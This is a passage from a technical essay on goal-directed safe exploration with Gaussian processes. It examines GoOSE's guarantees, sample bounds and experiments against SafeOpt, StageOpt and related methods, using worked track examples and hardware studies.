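Ruling out an unsafe goal takes slightly more measurements. If the oracle proposes position 18, the learner measures position 10 as before. It cannot certify 18 or 17 from position 12, because that would require values of 3 and 2.5 at position 12, so it goes down the ranking to position 16, which requires only 2. It measures 12, then 14, then 16. The readings at 16 show that q(16) is at most 0.2, so nothing can certify 17 or any position beyond it. Position 18 leaves the optimistic safe set after 16 measurements.

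If the oracle then proposes position 3, the learner also has to measure positions 8, 6 and 4, which brings the total to 28, only four fewer than full expansion. The saving therefore depends heavily on the oracle, and a run of badly scattered proposals can eliminate nearly all of it.

### Savings in simulation

All of the 2019 experiments depart from the algorithm as described. Turchetta and colleagues fixed the multiplier of the standard deviation at a small constant, as in the 2016 tests. They chose 3 because exploration is faster with it than with the theoretical value and, in their view, it is safe in practice. They also dropped the Lipschitz constant, which is hard to estimate for an unknown function, and used the confidence bounds directly to define the safe set and the expanders.

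The optimisation experiments compared GoOSE with SafeOpt and StageOpt on functions drawn at random from a Gaussian process, 40 on a line of 200 points and 10 on a 25-by-25 grid. The score was the average gap between the value of the options measured and the best value within safe reach. It included measurements taken for safety as well as those chosen by the oracle. GoOSE reduced this gap faster in both cases. Its advantage was greater on the grid, where the edge of the safe set contains many more points that are irrelevant to finding the best option.

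This design suits GoOSE. The same function served as both value and safety constraint, so options near the safety limit were bound to be poor, and each measurement of one worsened a method's score. If the best option lay at the safety limit, as is common when engineers push a machine for speed, a method that explores the edge would waste fewer measurements. Still, the average is a sensible score for anyone affected by the result of every trial, such as a patient.

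The tests on route-finding are larger and use a more neutral measure, the number of measurements a method takes to find a first safe path from a start to a goal. The simulated worlds were square grids with sides of 20 to 90 tiles, and an unsafe move ended in a failure state. Turchetta and colleagues generated 100 worlds of each size, 800 in all, with one start and one goal in each. They compared three methods:

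- GoOSE, with a priority that estimates the total cost of going from the start to the goal by way of the target. The part of the route beyond the target has extra weight, which favours finding some path early over finding the best one.
- SafeMDP, which takes no account of the goal.
- SEO, a method that Wachi and colleagues published in 2018. It looks for a near-optimal course of action under a given cost, and here the cost reflected the distance to the goal. SEO has no guarantee that it will find a path if one exists.

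GoOSE needed about 2.5 times fewer measurements than SafeMDP, and calculating the priorities added almost nothing to its computing time.

The last experiment returned to Mars. Turchetta and colleagues took terrain models of 16 sites, divided them into 10-metre tiles, and chose four pairs of start and goal at each, for 64 scenarios. The maps were 100 to 150 tiles wide, so the largest covered an area 1.5 kilometres across. The slope limit was again 25°. For each site they first tuned the Gaussian process with 1,000 noisy measurements at random places, which in reality could come from satellite images. The results are geometric means relative to SafeMDP:

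| Method | Measurements to first path | Cost of exploration route | Computing time per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GoOSE | 30.0% | 12.7% | 37.8% |
| SEO | 38.4% | 0.7% | 518% |

GoOSE found a path with less than a third of the measurements SafeMDP needed. This probably understates the saving over full expansion, because the count for SafeMDP also stopped at the first path, long before it would have finished mapping the site. If each iteration takes one measurement, multiplying the first and last columns gives an estimate of total computing time. By that estimate, GoOSE takes about 11% as long as SafeMDP, and SEO takes about twice as long as SafeMDP. SEO is slow because it solves two full planning problems at each iteration.

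SEO's route cost was about one-eighteenth of GoOSE's. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Turchetta and colleagues attributed this to the methods' different objectives, since SEO tries to keep route cost low and GoOSE tries to take few measurements. Route cost matters a great deal for a rover, which may need only seconds to measure a slope but a day to drive there, so a mission planner could reasonably prefer SEO and accept that it might miss a path. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that GoOSE could give lower priority to places far from the rover's current position, but the reported experiments don't include that version.

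### A rotating drive with changing loads

Another reviewer asked how easy it is to keep the pessimistic and optimistic safe sets up to date. Updating them turned out to be too slow on a real machine. In *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization*, König, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) adapted GoOSE to tune the three adjustable settings of a controller for a rotational axis drive, a motorised positioning device used in semiconductor plants and other industries. They wanted the drive to follow a planned movement as accurately as possible while keeping vibration and the largest position error within limits.

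They had to change several parts of the algorithm:

- **Certification.** Nobody knew the Lipschitz constant, so a setting counted as safe if its own confidence bounds were within the limits. To judge what might become safe, the algorithm used the slope of the model's estimate in place of L.
- **Search.** Instead of calculating the whole optimistic safe set, the algorithm moved a swarm of candidate settings through the space and checked for each one whether it could plausibly be safe. A candidate counted only if a single step from the edge of the certified set could certify it.
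- **Choice of measurement.** When a proposal was uncertain, the algorithm measured the expander closest to it first. The original rule takes the one with the greatest width.
- **Changing conditions.** The model received an extra input, the task parameter, which describes the current load or friction. The seed set had to contain a safe setting for every condition.

In simulation, König and colleagues compared this version with constrained Bayesian optimisation, which avoids settings it predicts to be unsafe but doesn't guarantee safety during learning. In all 10 runs, both methods reached the accuracy of an exhaustive search over 550 settings. GoOSE never broke a limit, but it took a median of 35.5 iterations, about twice the 18 that constrained Bayesian optimisation took. Of the iterations of constrained Bayesian optimisation, 27.8% broke a limit, some with vibration far beyond the acceptable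 level.

On the real drive, the researchers changed one of the controller's fixed correction factors every 50 iterations. The algorithm had not finished optimising when the first 50 iterations ended, but it needed only 16 iterations under the fifth and last condition. In a second test, the researchers wrapped elastic bands around the axis to increase the friction. The tracking error rose, then returned almost to normal within 10 iterations. When they took the bands off, the algorithm adapted almost at once. The algorithm stayed within the limits throughout both tests.

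The task parameter was essential to this record. Without it, the algorithm in simulation learned that aggressive settings were safe under a heavy load and kept using them after the load lightened, which broke both limits several times. On the real drive, the algorithm mostly stayed safe without the parameter but violated the limit on position error. A model without the parameter can't account for the same setting giving very different readings on different days, and its confidence bounds stop being reliable.

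These tests show that a modified GoOSE can run safely on real equipment, but they don't measure how much goal direction saves, because König and colleagues didn't run SafeOpt or StageOpt on the drive.

### Is the goal direction doing the work?

Other hardware studies come closer to answering that question, and their results are less favourable to GoOSE than the simulations. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) compared GoOSE with two versions of SafeOpt on a motion stage, one that searched a fixed grid of settings and one that searched without a grid. The grid-free version found better settings than the grid version in the time available. With those settings, the stage reached zero error about 120 milliseconds into a movement, the same as with GoOSE's settings, while with the manufacturer's automatic tuning it took 160. An undirected method with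 an efficient search can therefore match GoOSE on a problem with only a few settings to tune.

König, Krishnadas and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Bayesian Optimization for High-Precision Motion Systems*, removed the expanders from GoOSE. Their algorithm always tries the most promising certified setting. To make it expand the certified set, they chose the model's starting assumptions so that an unexplored setting counts as unsafe but might be better than anything seen so far. The uncertainty is greatest near the edge of the certified set, so the most promising setting is often there, and trying it enlarges the set.

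They ran both versions on a linear positioning axis for 135 iterations, switching the payload between 0.4 and 2 kilograms every 15 iterations. The version without expanders found good settings about as fast as the earlier GoOSE, or slightly faster. Its computing time stayed roughly constant, while the earlier version's grew with each new data point. In a longer test with varying step sizes, the version without expanders never broke the stability limit, whereas a table of settings interpolated from 1,900 recorded candidates often did and once triggered the emergency stop.

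The simplified rule is close to Safe-UCB. It works here because the search for better performance happens to lead outwards. On a machine where the route to the best setting passes through mediocre ones, it could get stuck as Safe-UCB did. The rule also depends on what König and colleagues call thoughtfully chosen parameters. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, an important next step for the field is to show, outside the laboratory, how engineers can determine such parameters in advance.

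### When a bad proposal wastes measurements

In a further benchmark, *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) tested GoOSE with the upper-limit rule as oracle and reports that its sample efficiency is "not always better than that of SafeOpt", one of the undirected methods GoOSE was meant to improve on.

The paper traces the problem to the oracle's early proposals. With little data, all distant options have about the same upper limit, so the oracle can easily propose a poor option far from the seed. That option stays in the optimistic safe set because the learner knows almost nothing about the region in between. GoOSE then tries to reach it and typically continues until it has measured every option in the initial safe set down to a width of ε. The loop ends only when the learner has settled whether the proposal is safe. New readings may show in the meantime that the option can't be the best,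 but GoOSE doesn't check for this.

GoOSE can make matters worse by choosing stepping stones based only on what a measurement could certify immediately. In a large space, it can spend many rounds on one bad proposal. SafeOpt also wastes samples by expanding in all directions, but some of those directions may lead to the best option.

The Mars rover had a fixed goal that was worth reaching, so this problem could not arise there. The 2.5-fold and threefold savings therefore apply best to problems where the goal is already known and only its safety is uncertain. Savings may be much smaller when the optimiser still has to find a goal worth reaching.

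GoOSE is also still used as a baseline. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, tested it on a simulated robot crossing eight hazardous landscapes, where each move went in the intended direction only 35% of the time and otherwise slipped diagonally. GoOSE could check its next intended position and replan if that looked unsafe. Over 80 trials, it reached the goal in 35% and entered an unsafe position in the other 65%, while their own method, which allows for slipping, succeeded every time. GoOSE is designed for actions that always lead to a known place, so these failures come from using it where that assumption doesn't hold. The trials didn't include an undirected method, so they give no new estimate of how many measurements a goal saves.

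## Does aiming at points outside the safe set weaken the guarantees?

Sui and colleagues proved their theorems for learners that always measure the most uncertain expander (or potential maximiser). GoOSE instead chooses measurements for what they could reveal about options the learner may not try yet, so those theorems don't directly apply to it. Its safety guarantee is still exactly as strong, and the upper bound on the number of measurements is essentially the same. Completeness becomes conditional, because GoOSE certifies the whole reachable safe set only if the oracle keeps selecting options that require it.

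### Safety does not depend on the target

Every trial is safe if the confidence bounds contain q for all options at all times and the learner tries only certified options. This guarantee does not depend on why the learner chooses a particular trial. If an oracle kept proposing position 19 on the track, the learner would measure certified positions until 19 left the optimistic safe set, and it would never go to 19. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) obtains safety in the same way for machines whose laws of motion are unknown, by executing only plans from a pessimistic safe set.

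The formula for β from Chowdhury and Gopalan keeps the confidence intervals valid even though GoOSE and its oracle rely heavily on earlier readings to choose what to measure. Choosing measurements this way can spoil an ordinary confidence interval. For example, a researcher who keeps collecting data until the result looks good will often get a good-looking result by luck. The formula covers any way of choosing measurements from past readings, as long as the noise in each new reading is well behaved given everything that came before. The oracle can therefore use every past reading, but not the noise in the next one.

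GoOSE also applies the certification rule repeatedly after a single measurement, so it may certify a long chain of options that nobody has measured. This is no riskier than certifying one option at a time, because the failure probability δ already covers the event that any bound is wrong. If no bound is wrong, each link of the chain is a valid deduction, and a chain of 50 is as safe as a chain of one. For the same reason, the learner doesn't use up any of δ when it takes on a new goal.

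### GoOSE's theorem

Turchetta and colleagues make the same assumptions as in their 2016 SafeMDP theorem. Under these assumptions, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for any priority function.

Every option that GoOSE visits is safe. Also, after at most t* measurements of q,

reachable safe set for tolerance ε ⊆ optimistic safe set ⊆ pessimistic safe set ⊆ reachable safe set for tolerance 0

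where ⊆ means "lies inside" and t* comes from the same condition as in 2016:

t* / (β²·γ) ≥ C·N / ε².

As before, N is the number of options in the reachable safe set for tolerance 0, and C = 8/ln(1 + 1/s²) for noise variance s².

As the learner explores, the optimistic set shrinks and the pessimistic set grows until the pessimistic set contains the optimistic one. The oracle can then propose only points that the learner has already certified as safe, so there is nothing left to explore.

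The guarantees hold for any priority function. A function that ranks the targets furthest from the goal first would waste many measurements, but the learner would stay safe and t* would be the same.

Straight after stating the theorem, Turchetta and colleagues qualify its second half by noting that GoOSE reaches the bound only if the oracle requires it. GoOSE measures q only when the oracle has proposed an uncertified option. In the previous section's run towards position 15, it stopped after 12 measurements with positions 8 to 16 certified, and it would certify nothing more until the oracle made a new proposal. So t* limits how much exploration the oracle can require, but GoOSE may never map the whole reachable safe set.

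### Why the order of measurements does not matter

StageOpt's proof depends on the order of measurements, because it needs each new width to be no greater than the earlier ones in the same stage. GoOSE doesn't ensure this. When the target changes, the learner may move from an option it knows fairly well to one it hardly knows, so the widths can go up again. Turchetta and colleagues therefore count the readings at each option separately, including those from before the safe set last grew. The proof has five steps:

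1. **Repeated readings narrow the bounds.** The squared widths of all measurements add up to at most C·β²·γ. The width at a given option x can only fall, so after n readings of x its square is at most the average of the n squared widths at x. This gives width ≤ √(C·β²·γ/n).
2. **No option needs many readings.** Let T be the smallest whole number that is at least C·β²·γ/ε², with β and γ taken at time t*. After T readings, the width at x is at most ε. GoOSE measures only options whose width is above ε, so it never measures x again.
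3. **There are finitely many options.** The learner measures only certified options, and those all lie among the N options in the reachable safe set for tolerance 0. It therefore takes at most N·T measurements, in whatever order.
4. **The safe set can't get stuck early.** Once every certified option has a width of at most ε, either the safe set grows or it already contains the reachable safe set for tolerance ε. This is the same step as in StageOpt's proof.
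5. **The optimistic set ends up inside the pessimistic one.** Every certified option now has a width of at most ε, so the ε in the optimistic test does its work: any option that passes that test from a certified one also passes the certification rule. Repeating the argument outwards from the certified set covers the whole optimistic set.

The first inclusion in the theorem is easier to prove. Since u(z) is never below q(z), an option in the reachable safe set for tolerance ε always passes the optimistic test, so GoOSE can't drop it by mistake.

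In the track example, four readings settle a position and 15 positions are reachable, so GoOSE can take at most 60 measurements. This bound holds for every priority function and every sequence of proposals.

GoOSE measures the widest of the candidate options. This may help in practice, but the proof doesn't use it, so the guarantee would be the same if GoOSE picked a candidate at random.

### What the oracle ends up with

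A corollary of the theorem applies to deterministic oracles, which always make the same proposal from the same data and the same list of options. For such an oracle, there is a set S, lying between the reachable safe sets for tolerance ε and tolerance 0, such that the learner ends up trying the options the oracle would have chosen if given S at the start. Starting without this almost exact set of safe options therefore adds at most t* measurements of q.

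On the track, the reachable safe set is positions 3 to 15 for a tolerance of 0.2 and positions 2 to 16 for a tolerance of 0. So with the tolerance set to 0.2, S contains every position from 3 to 15 and may or may not contain 2 and 16. If the oracle has its own guarantee, such as finding the best option on any list it receives, that guarantee applies to S. This is how GoOSE achieves near-optimality without a separate proof about optimisation.

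The corollary assumes only that the oracle is deterministic, but it seems to need a slightly stronger assumption. GoOSE gives the oracle a list that is too long at first and removes options later. The early choices match those from S only if removing options that the oracle didn't choose leaves its choice unchanged. The upper-limit rule meets this condition, since the option with the highest upper limit on a long list still has the highest on any shorter list that contains it.

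An oracle that always proposes the middle of its list lacks this property. On the track, it would begin with positions 0 to 20 and propose position 10, which is in the seed set, so the learner would try it at once. The middles of the four possible sets S are all at position 8 or 9 (taking the lower of the two middle positions when the number is even), so no S would have led to position 10. This doesn't threaten safety, and ordinary optimisers that maximise a score do have the property, but "almost any oracle" is slightly too broad for this result.

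### A shorter proof without the number of options

The factor N in GoOSE's bound is awkward because it depends on how finely engineers divide a machine's settings. A grid with ten times as many points makes both N and the right-hand side of the condition ten times larger, although the machine hasn't changed. For a continuous range of settings, N is infinite and the bound is useless.

*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) removed this factor with a much shorter proof. Its learner may measure any certified option whose width is at least ε, and stops when none are left.

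Before a measurement at x, the model's standard deviation there is σ(x), and the width is at most 2β·σ(x). The measurement yields ½·ln(1 + σ²(x)/s²) units of information about q. If the kernel satisfies k(x,x) ≤ 1, then σ(x) is at most 1, and

4σ²(x) ≤ C·½·ln(1 + σ²(x)/s²).

C is chosen so that the two sides are equal when σ(x) = 1. Multiplying by β² shows that the squared width is at most C·β² times the information gained, so sampling a wide option always yields a lot of information.

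Now add up all n measurements. Together they can yield at most γ units of information, so their squared widths add up to at most C·β²·γ. Each squared width is at least ε², because the rule forbids measuring narrower options. Therefore n·ε² ≤ C·β²·γ, or

n / (β²·γ) ≤ C / ε².

For the usual kernels, β²·γ grows more slowly than n, so the left-hand side eventually exceeds any fixed number and the learner has to stop. At that point every certified option has a width below ε, a condition used in the rest of the completeness argument.

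GoOSE's proof uses the same inequality but gets a much looser bound from it. It considers one option at a time and allows each to use up the whole total of C·β²·γ, even though all the options share that total. A learner that has gained most of the available information from one option can gain little more from the others.

GoOSE already measures only points whose confidence intervals are wider than ε, so the shorter proof applies without changing the algorithm. The factor N came from how Turchetta and colleagues counted in their proof.

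Not every method is known to meet the condition that β²·γ grows slowly. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* states that its bound is finite only if the multiplier for the confidence bounds grows no faster than the square root of the number of measurements, but does not show that this holds in general.

### What the bounds come to in numbers

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the tolerance is ε = 0.1, then s² = 0.01, C = 8/ln(101) ≈ 1.73, and C/ε² ≈ 173. If, for illustration, β is held at 3, the constant from the 2019 experiments, and γ at 10, then β²·γ = 90.

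| Grid | GoOSE's original bound | Bound by the shorter proof |
|---|---|---|
| 500 reachable options | 7.8 million | 15,600 |
| 5,000 reachable options, same function on a finer grid | 78 million | 15,600 |

The limit of about 15,600 measurements comes from dividing the 10 available units of information by 0.00064, the minimum each permitted measurement must yield. In practice, early measurements yield far more. The first reading of an unexplored option gives about 2.3 units, so a real learner runs out of useful measurements long before reaching the limit.

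These figures are too low for both bounds, because γ does not stay at 10. The formula for repeated readings gives about 10.2 units for 7.8 million readings of a single option, so γ must be higher than 10 by then, and GoOSE's true bound is larger than the table shows.

The shorter bound has no explicit factor for the number of options, but it can still depend, through γ, on how many of them behave independently. The bound stays the same on a finer grid because measurements at neighbouring points on a smooth function give nearly the same information. If the model treated all 500 options as unrelated, measuring one would give no information about the others, and γ after n measurements would be 250·ln(1 + n/5). Solving the condition with this γ gives about 5.4 million measurements.

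On the track with β²·γ = 10, the shorter proof lowers the bound for full expansion from nearly 7,000 measurements to 433. The actual run took 32, so even the improved bound is more than ten times the number used.

### The worst case is no better than full expansion

These worst-case bounds don't show that goal-directed exploration needs fewer samples than full expansion. The two original bounds have the same form, apart from an unnecessary extra 1 in StageOpt's theorem. The bound of 15,600 from the shorter proof also applies to StageOpt, because StageOpt stops measuring once its widest expander is below ε, so all of its measurements satisfy the condition on width.

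A better proof could not fix this, because in some problems reaching the goal requires measuring almost everything. With the seed at position 4 on the track and the goal at position 16, the learner has to measure positions 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, which takes 24 measurements. Full expansion from the same seed also measures positions 2 and 16, for a total of 32. If the track between the seed and the goal were 1,000 positions longer, the goal-directed learner would still save only the eight measurements at the two ends. A worst-case bound has to cover tracks like this one, as well as oracles that propose widely scattered options.

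The bound is also the same whether the priority function heads straight for the goal or picks at random among the certified options with large widths. So the theory shows that aiming at a goal does no harm in the worst case, while the evidence that it helps comes from experiments, such as the 2.5-fold saving on simulated grids.

One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Turchetta and colleagues asked whether its advantage in efficiency over an earlier method was "reflected in the theoretical guarantees". Another wrote that the guarantees resembled those of prior work and that the difference was empirical. Both were right to raise this, though it is useful to prove that a method's worst case is no worse when the method skips most of the usual measurements.

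### How a careless rule can fail

The theorem allows any priority function, but it assumes the rest of GoOSE's procedure is followed. Several reasonable-sounding rules for pursuing a goal break another part of the procedure, so a guarantee no longer holds.

A robot that always measures the certified place closest to its goal may never find a way there. For example, a long wall might stand between the robot and the goal. Place A is certified and right against the wall, 2 metres from the goal. The only gap in the wall is further along, and the way to it starts at B, which is also certified but 9 metres from the goal. The robot will measure A forever because A is closer. Safe-UCB has the same problem, with value in place of distance. Prajapat and colleagues warn that a strategy of this kind can get stuck because it doesn't actively explore the constraint.

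The remedy is to measure the nearest certified place *whose width is at least ε*. After finitely many readings, A's width falls below ε, and the robot has to move on to the next nearest place that qualifies. If nothing near the wall opens a way through, the robot eventually reaches B.

Learners that certify an option directly from its own lower limit can end up measuring a known option because it resembles the goal. Suppose the model gives the goal a correlation of 0.8 with option A and 0.5 with option B, A and B are unrelated, and q is 1 at both. Before any data, every option has an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner that ranks options by these initial correlations always measures A.

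| What the learner knows almost exactly | Estimate at the goal | Standard deviation | Lower limit with β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.60 | −1.0 |
| A and B | 1.3 | 0.33 | 0.3 |

The lower limit at the goal never gets above about −1.0, however often the learner measures A. Measuring B as well would certify the goal. The condition on width also prevents the learner from measuring only A forever, because it rules out A once the learner knows A well enough.

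Even perfect knowledge of both options leaves a standard deviation of 0.33 at the goal. *Transductive Active Learning* uses the term "irreducible uncertainty" for the part of the variance that no permitted measurement can remove. Methods such as the one in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) avoid this problem differently, by calculating how much a new measurement would add to what the learner knows about options outside the safe set.

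A learner that measures only positions that could certify the goal directly may stop before reaching a goal that is safe and reachable. In the corridor example, the seed is at position 4 and the goal is at 16. After the readings at position 4, the upper limit at position 6 is 2.2, but q(6) would have to be at least 5 to certify position 16 in one step. No certified position could certify the goal directly, so the learner has nothing to measure and stops. GoOSE avoids this by going down its ranking to nearer targets.

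GoOSE rejected position 18 on the track after 16 measurements. A learner that never drops an unsafe goal could keep measuring position 16, although no number of readings there can help. If it respects the condition on width, it could instead work through the remaining certified positions until it has nothing left to measure. It would still be safe and its running time would still be finite, but it would never try position 3 or any other goal the oracle might have suggested next.

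**Dropping a goal too early.** The opposite mistake is to drop a goal because it looks unsafe under the pessimistic bounds. The learner should drop a goal only when it fails the optimistic test. For example, after the first four readings at position 10, the lower limit for position 15 is 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −1.5, yet position 15 is safe and the learner can certify it eight measurements later.

The learner can get stuck if the optimistic test leaves out the tolerance ε that decides when it stops measuring. Suppose ε = 0.2, L = 0.5, and the learner has measured a certified option z until its bounds are [0.4, 0.6]. The goal is one unit away from z and fails the certification rule, since 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. Without ε, the goal would pass the optimistic test, since 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The learner could then neither try the goal nor drop it, and it couldn't measure z again because the width of the bounds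 is already down to ε. With ε in the test, the result is 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the learner drops the goal. It may lose a safe option this way, but only one outside the reachable safe set for tolerance ε, which the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover.

Shinde and colleagues reuse GoOSE's way of choosing targets and its condition on width, but they define both the pessimistic and the optimistic test with the same ε. The two margins no longer make up for the remaining width, so as written a goal could get stuck in this way. This didn't stop the robot in any of their 80 trials.

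### Conditions that are enough

The failures point to what a goal-directed rule has to do:

- It tries and measures only certified options, and where the learner has to travel, it uses only certified routes there and back.
- It measures only where the width is above ε.
- While a goal is undecided, it keeps measuring options that could help, including those that only bring the learner closer.
- It drops a goal when the goal fails the optimistic test, with an ε that matches the condition on width, and not before.

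The first condition gives safety. The second limits the number of measurements, as the shorter proof shows. The third and fourth ensure that the learner eventually certifies or drops every goal. As long as a goal is in the optimistic safe set but not certified, some certified option that could help has a width above ε, and the learner can't go on finding such options forever.

The limit applies to the whole run rather than to each goal, because all the measurements draw on the same γ units of information. In the example above, an oracle that makes a hundred hopeless proposals in a row can't push the total past 15,600, because each failed attempt leaves less uncertainty for the next. So although GoOSE can waste measurements on an optimiser's early guesses, the waste is bounded, even if the bound is high.

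Near-optimality also requires a stopping condition. Prajapat and colleagues treat a goal as the place with the lowest value of a known loss function, such as the distance to a destination. After each measurement, their learner compares the best place in the optimistic safe set with the best place in the pessimistic safe set. If the best place in the pessimistic set is at least as good, the learner goes there and stops. Otherwise, it takes another measurement as close as possible to the best place in the optimistic set.

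This works because the optimistic safe set always contains everything in the reachable safe set for tolerance ε. If a certified place is at least as good as anything in the optimistic set, it is also at least as good as anything the learner could have reached by exploring further. The learner can then stop, even if most of the map is unexplored. Prajapat and colleagues prove that it reaches this stopping point within the same number of measurements as full expansion, and that its average loss over time then approaches the best achievable one at a rate of 1/τ, where τ is the time elapsed. Their algorithm for controlling moving machines, SageMPC, uses this rule.

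The stopping rule is simple here because the learner knows the loss function in advance. If the learner also has to learn the value f from noisy readings, it can only compare bounds on the values, and the guarantee needs a margin for f like the one in StageOpt's second stage.

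## What is given up when the safe set is left incomplete?

A learner that stops once it has reached its goal may never determine whether most of the other options are safe. Full expansion certifies every option in the reachable safe set, whereas GoOSE guarantees a decision only on the options the oracle suggests.

The two guarantees differ only in which options the learner is asked to check. GoOSE would complete the safe set if its oracle proposed every undecided option in turn, and the bound on measurements that Turchetta and colleagues prove for any oracle would still hold. Prajapat and colleagues describe a similar change to SageMPC. To map everything, the learner heads for the most uncertain place that it might be able to reach and leave safely, and it stops only when no place within safe reach has a width of ε or more. An operator can therefore finish an urgent task first and complete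 the map later, using the measurements already taken.

Until then, the learner's records need three labels: certified, rejected and undecided. After the run to position 15 on the track, positions 8 to 16 are certified and the other 12 are undecided, although six of those are safe. Treating "not certified" as "unsafe" would wrongly rule out those six.

GoOSE can also miss a valuable region because of an error in the oracle's model. If the model wrongly predicts that the region is worthless, the oracle never suggests a point there, and the learner may never take a reading that could correct the model. Full expansion would at least send the learner into the region, if it is safe to reach.

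### Three goals in a row

Suppose the oracle proposes position 15 on the track, then 18, then 3. The learner keeps everything it has learned when the goal changes.

| Goal | Positions measured | New measurements | Total | Outcome | Certified afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10, 12, 14 | 12 | 12 | certified | 8 to 16 |
| 18 | 16 | 4 | 16 | rejected | 8 to 16 |
| 3 | 8, 6, 4 | 12 | 28 | certified | 2 to 16 |

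The learner needs only four new measurements to reject position 18 because it uses L to tighten its upper bounds. For example, it has certified position 15 but never measured it. Since q(16) is at most 0.2, q(15) can be at most 0.7, and certifying even position 17 from there would require q(15) to be at least 1. The same kind of calculation rules out the other certified positions.

Without this use of L, the learner would have to measure all 15 safe positions before it could reject the goal. Rejecting an option is generally harder than certifying it, because one good reading nearby is enough to certify it, but to reject it the learner has to show that no certified option could lead there.

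After 28 measurements, the learner has certified all 15 safe positions, the same set that full expansion certifies with 32. The four skipped measurements, all at position 2, would show that position 1 is out of reach. Without them, the learner can't determine that its safe set is complete. If the oracle proposes position 1 as a goal, the learner takes those four measurements and the total reaches 32. No sequence of goals on this track can raise the total further, because the learner measures only the eight positions that full expansion measures.

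The worst-case bound covers the whole run, so it doesn't grow with the number of goals. After the run in the table, any goal between positions 2 and 16 requires no more samples.

### Waiting and travelling

The learner loses time when a new goal arrives. It needs 12 measurements before it can try position 3, whereas a learner with a finished map could go there at once. If each measurement takes a day, as it can for a mobile-network antenna, the learner waits 12 days.

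Whether an incomplete safe set matters depends on when measurements are easiest to take. If a factory has a quiet month before production starts and every interruption afterwards is expensive, it would do well to map the whole safe set in that month, even if it never uses half of the set. If production starts on the first day, there is little reason to map the whole set in advance. In the earlier example, full expansion needed 28 measurements to certify position 3 because it happened to explore the right-hand side first.

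A machine that has to travel can also waste a lot of movement, which a count of measurements does not show. In the run in the table, a robot that visits each certified goal travels 19 steps. Suppose the oracle instead proposes, in order, 13, 7, 15, 5, 17 and 3. The learner measures the same seven positions and again takes 28 measurements, but the robot keeps crossing the track and travels 51 steps. A full expansion that explores the right side and then the left takes 20 steps, without visiting the goals.

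Prajapat and colleagues put a limit on the time lost. Their learner finishes within n*·(T + T_c), where n* is the maximum number of measurements, T is the time allowed for a trip out to a measurement and back, and T_c is the time it may need to cross the area known to be safe. The limit is the same for full and goal-directed exploration. It allows a complete trip for every measurement, so it holds even if the robot changes direction each time.

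### When the map itself is the product

In some tasks, the result is defective if any option is left undecided. A survey team reporting which parts of a slope are passable can't leave out the parts it had no reason to visit. A manufacturer listing a machine's safe settings in the manual can't leave any out either, because a customer might need any of them. Goal direction saves no samples in these tasks unless the team or manufacturer can rule out some options as irrelevant in advance.

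A learner may also have to explore before anyone has chosen a goal. In one version of this problem, reward-free reinforcement learning, the learner explores first and must then produce a good plan for whatever reward it is given. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) proves that a safety constraint adds very little to the number of samples this takes. The constraint there limits the expected total cost of a course of action, which is weaker than requiring q(x) ≥ 0 at every step. The result compares safe exploration with unconstrained exploration, so it doesn't show that broad exploration takes few samples compared with pursuing one known goal.

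Some tasks can be done without the whole map, even though they seem to need it. *Near-Optimal Multi-Agent Learning for Safe Coverage Control* (Prajapat, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) considers several drones that must position themselves so that their sensors cover as many gorilla nests as possible while avoiding dangerous weather. At the start, the drones know neither where the nests are nor where the weather is bad. Each drone covers a disc around its position, and only places that a drone could safely reach count towards the total. The drones therefore have to find out whether places that none of them will visit are safe, but only inside the discs they finally choose.

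Their algorithm, SafeMaC, uses GoOSE for the safety part and repeats three steps:

1. It chooses the discs that would cover the most nests if the density of nests and the safe area were both as favourable as the data allow.
2. While the density inside these discs is still too uncertain, it sends the drones to measure it, and uses GoOSE to certify any measuring place that isn't yet certified.
3. Once the density is clear, it settles the safety of the remaining undecided places inside the discs. If this changes the area that the drones might be able to reach, it chooses new discs.

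SafeMaC stops when its density estimate is accurate enough and the safety of every place inside the discs has been decided. Finding the exact best positions for several drones is too hard even with a perfect map, so the algorithm places them one at a time. The theorem guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage, less a small tolerance. In the worst case SafeMaC explores the entire environment, and its bound on the number of safety measurements has the same form as GoOSE's, which also depends on the number of reachable places.

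The simulations used three drones on a 30-by-30 grid, with 50 runs in each of three kinds of environment. One used real counts of gorilla nests from a sanctuary, with cloud cover representing bad weather. SafeMaC's solutions were about as good as those of a two-stage method that first maps the whole safe area, and it was up to 50% more sample-efficient. A third method, which stayed in the certified area and learned about safety only incidentally, finished quickly but got stuck with much poorer coverage. Like the GoOSE experiments, these runs used a fixed multiplier of 3 for the safety bounds.

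### A blocked goal can require the whole map

Goal-directed exploration saves the fewest samples when the goal is unreachable and there are many ways around the obstacle. On the straight track, by contrast, the learner could reject position 18 after exploring only the right-hand side, because no other route led there.

If the ends of the track are joined so that position 0 is next to position 20, and q is still negative from 17 to 20 and at 0 and 1, the learner again measures 10, 12, 14 and 16 and finds the way blocked. This time it can't reject position 18, because there might be a safe route through 2, 1, 0, 20 and 19. It has to measure 8, 6, 4 and 2 as well, and rejects the goal after 32 measurements, the same number that full expansion takes.

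The same happens to a robot in a closed room with a goal outside. Any stretch of wall might contain a door, so the robot has to check every stretch before it can give up. The priority function only determines the order of the checks.

A cleverer algorithm couldn't avoid this. Suppose it rejected position 18 on the ring after measuring everything except position 2. Its readings would also fit a function that stays near 1 from position 2 all the way round to position 19. Position 18 is safe and reachable on that function, so the algorithm would be wrong. To be right in both cases, it has to take measurements that distinguish the two functions.

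### How much does a learner have to explore?

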